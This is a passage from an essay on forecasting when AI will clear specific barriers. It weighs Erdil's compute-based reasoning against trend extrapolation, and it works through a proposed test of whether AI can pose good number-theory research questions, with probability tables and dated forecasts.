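To multiply probabilities, forecasters need one for each barrier, and they disagree about how to estimate it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI), warned against extrapolating from what AI can do today. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could take over only tasks that a programmer could spell out as a set of rules. Machine learning proved this wrong within a few years. Economists then described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it did not mention answering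 questions, programming or mathematics.

Erdil applied the same criticism to Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Cutting the cost of that 4.6% by about 15% makes the economy about 0.7% more productive. Erdil thought this estimate was reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but it leaves out everything that AI cannot do at all yet but will learn to do.

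For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the human brain. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. AI companies already have that much computing power, and usually enough data, so the missing ingredient is a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, by Erdil's estimate, while AI developers had spent somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. If the method is equally likely to turn up at each tenfold increase, and spending rises a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is

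3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

The lower starting figure gives 16%. Erdil halved the 20% figure to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, then said the true figure should be significantly higher than that, because companies can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The calculation shows that human-level AI by 2030 was not absurd, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular barrier will fall. Its answer depends heavily on the limit of 10⁴⁵. If 10⁴⁰ would be enough, the chance rises from 20% to 30%. Erdil's argument did better at predicting the order in which barriers would fall. Sight and movement evolved over a far longer period than scientific reasoning, so people are probably not especially good at scientific reasoning, and Erdil expected AI to reach human level in it early. AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit that prediction well.

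But forecasters who trusted arguments over trends have also lost badly. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* called a claim of a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within 3 to 7 years strongly overstated, and offered to bet on a set of milestones. Both conceded in 2023. One of them wrote, in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that he had not noticed that past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Litt's arguments about creativity failed in a similar way. He told Epoch AI that saturating FrontierMath would not be relevant to the kind of open-ended search he hoped AI would do. OpenAI released its 372 families of results within weeks of a model scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

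Forecasting from a trend works best when someone knows how much of the measured quantity is needed to solve a problem. Litt described computational number theorists who use only the growth of computing power to predict the year a problem will be solved, and who are usually about right. They can do this because they know roughly how many calculations the search will take.

Erdil and the trend-followers disagree less than it seems, because he accepts that trends are often the better guide once AI can do a task at some minimal level. If a success rate has risen from 5% to 15%, a forecaster can extend it along the logistic curve, but if it is still zero, there is no trend to extend, and the forecaster has to reason about how hard the task is and what it resembles. It is therefore very important to know whether a measured score of zero reflects a true success rate of zero.

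### Forecasting one barrier

In *Daniel Litt*, Li and Litt (2026) describe models that can work through laborious calculations and search enormous spaces but still struggle to identify the right questions. This barrier is a useful example because nobody disputes that it remained in September 2026, and it is close to abilities that AI has recently gained.

A forecaster has to begin by defining what would count as a barrier falling, because otherwise a rule written afterwards can determine whether it fell. When the M₂₃ problem was solved, Epoch AI first credited people, because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it added a label for problems that people and AI had solved together, and suggested counting these as AI solutions whenever someone needs a yes-or-no answer.

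Forecasters might use the following rule to decide when AI can ask good questions. An AI reads the published work in some part of number theory and writes 100 research questions without guidance. Three specialists read them, mixed with unpublished questions by other mathematicians. A question passes if at least two of the specialists would be happy to have solved it, and the barrier has fallen when 10% of the AI's questions pass. The human questions show whether the panel is too harsh. This rule will miss questions whose importance becomes clear only after decades, but a rule that included them would take decades to give a result, which would make it useless for forecasting.

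Forecasters should also consider partial successes. In August 2026, Anthropic set an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The model didn't solve it, but it made progress. Mathematicians had proved the claim for at least 41.6% of those points, and the model raised that figure to 67.2% (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. That may have been right about the mathematics, since Alpöge's own timeline of the proof starts in October with a different idea, but it was wrong as a forecast. The result showed what the model could do, and models were improving every few months. After Weil's partial success, by contrast,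 mathematicians had to wait for a new idea, and their own abilities didn't improve much in the meantime.

The signs that AI can come up with good questions are fainter. While working on the Riemann proof, Claude proposed a step so unexpected that Alpöge thought it would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. This showed originality in answering somebody else's question, so it should raise the forecast a little, but less than if Claude had asked a good question itself.

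If none of the 100 questions in the test passes, the success rate could still be close to 3%. If each question has a chance *p* of passing, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. With a slope like ARC-AGI's and 14 points of progress a year, a rate of 3% would reach 10% in about five months. Zero successes on a smaller test are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each of its open problems, and a model with an even chance of success would fail all four about 6% of the time. Some of those problems, between 10% and 40% on Epoch AI's rough guess, are also probably impossible, so a model may fail all four runs for that reason.

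The 100 failures might also be due to a lack of effort. Before drawing conclusions, the testers should give the model more computing power, let it work through thousands of examples before it writes anything, and have it choose its best questions from a much longer list. In March, this kind of retest showed that three other models could solve the first of Epoch AI's open problems. But retesting has limits. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by various models in 2025 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that further runs would not raise the total above 70% and that the rest would require better models.

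If the retest also gives zero in 100, the forecaster has to ask what this barrier has in common with those that have already fallen. Good mathematical questions come from the same literature as good proofs, but no computer can grade the questions. Labs could train models on a substitute measure, such as how many known results would follow from a conjecture, but a model might learn to produce conjectures that score well and interest nobody. *Understanding AI* raises the same doubt more broadly, suggesting that AI might still struggle to plan a wedding even if it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

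That uncertainty is mostly about pace, so the forecast should cover several paces. The table shows how long the pass rate would take to reach 10% from three possible present rates. The fast and middle paces use the slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, respectively, assuming the index rises 14 points a year. The slow pace is the yearly gain that Mertens and colleagues found in ordinary written work.

| Pass rate now | Fast pace (years) | Middle pace (years) | Slow pace (years) |
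|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 6.3 | 17.1 |

One hundred failures are likely if the rate is 0.01% or 0.1%, but have only a 37% chance if it is 1%. Someone who thought the three rates equally likely before the test should now give them probabilities of about 44%, 40% and 16%. If the three paces are equally likely, and there is a 20% chance that none of this applies and the barrier lasts beyond 2050, the December 2026 forecast is a 4% chance that the barrier falls by the end of 2027, 31% by the end of 2029, 50% by early 2033 and 80% by 2044.

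The weights are guesses, and a forecaster who expects AI to keep speeding up its own research would give the fast column more weight. But forecasters can update a forecast in this form as evidence arrives. If the barrier remains at the end of 2029, that rules out the fast column and the shortest time in the middle column, and the median moves from 2033 to 2038.
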